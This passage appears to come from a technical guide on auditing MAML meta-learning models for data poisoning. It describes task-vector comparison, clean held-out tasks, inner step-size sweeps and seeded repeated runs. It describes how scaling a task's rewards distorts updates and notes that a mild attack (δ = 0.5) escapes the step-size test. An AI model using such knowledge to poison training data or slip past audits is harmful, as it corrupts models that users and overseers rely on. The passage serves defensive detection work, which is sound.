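An auditor can also compare the inner updates across tasks. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) identified most of the poisoned tasks from task vectors, which record how training on a task changes the parameters. In MAML, the corresponding vector is the inner update θ' − θ. Multiplying one task's rewards by a factor changes the vector's length, and a negative factor reverses its direction. Unusual tasks can also produce unusual vectors without manipulation, so the auditor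 should treat such vectors as a reason to inspect the samples, not as proof.

To test clean adaptation, the auditor needs tasks from a source the suspected attacker couldn't reach. In the same continual-learning experiments, accuracy looked reasonable on a poisoned validation set but dropped significantly on clean test data. Validation tasks from the training pipeline could hide an attack on MAML in the same way. The auditor should adapt the initialisation exactly as a user would and compare its scores with those of an initialisation trained on trusted data.

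Trying several inner step sizes takes little compute and sometimes gives further evidence of manipulation. In the two-task example, the clean initialisation adapts best with a step size of about 0.11, and the one corrupted by δ = 2 adapts best with 0.20. But after an attack with δ = 0.5, the best step size is about 0.12, which is too close to the clean value for this test to detect the attack.

Repeated training shows how much results vary by chance. If the returns of honest runs have a standard deviation of 30, a gap of 40 points between one suspect run and one trusted run is less than one standard error. The same gap between the averages of ten suspect runs and ten trusted runs is about three standard errors.

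To check a fixed data set for poisoning, the auditor should train with the same set of seeds on the suspect data and on trusted data from the same task distribution. Changing only the seeds isn't enough, because every run still learns from the same false samples. A consistent performance gap between the two groups of runs suggests a problem with the data. If both groups perform equally badly, the code or settings are more likely to be the cause.
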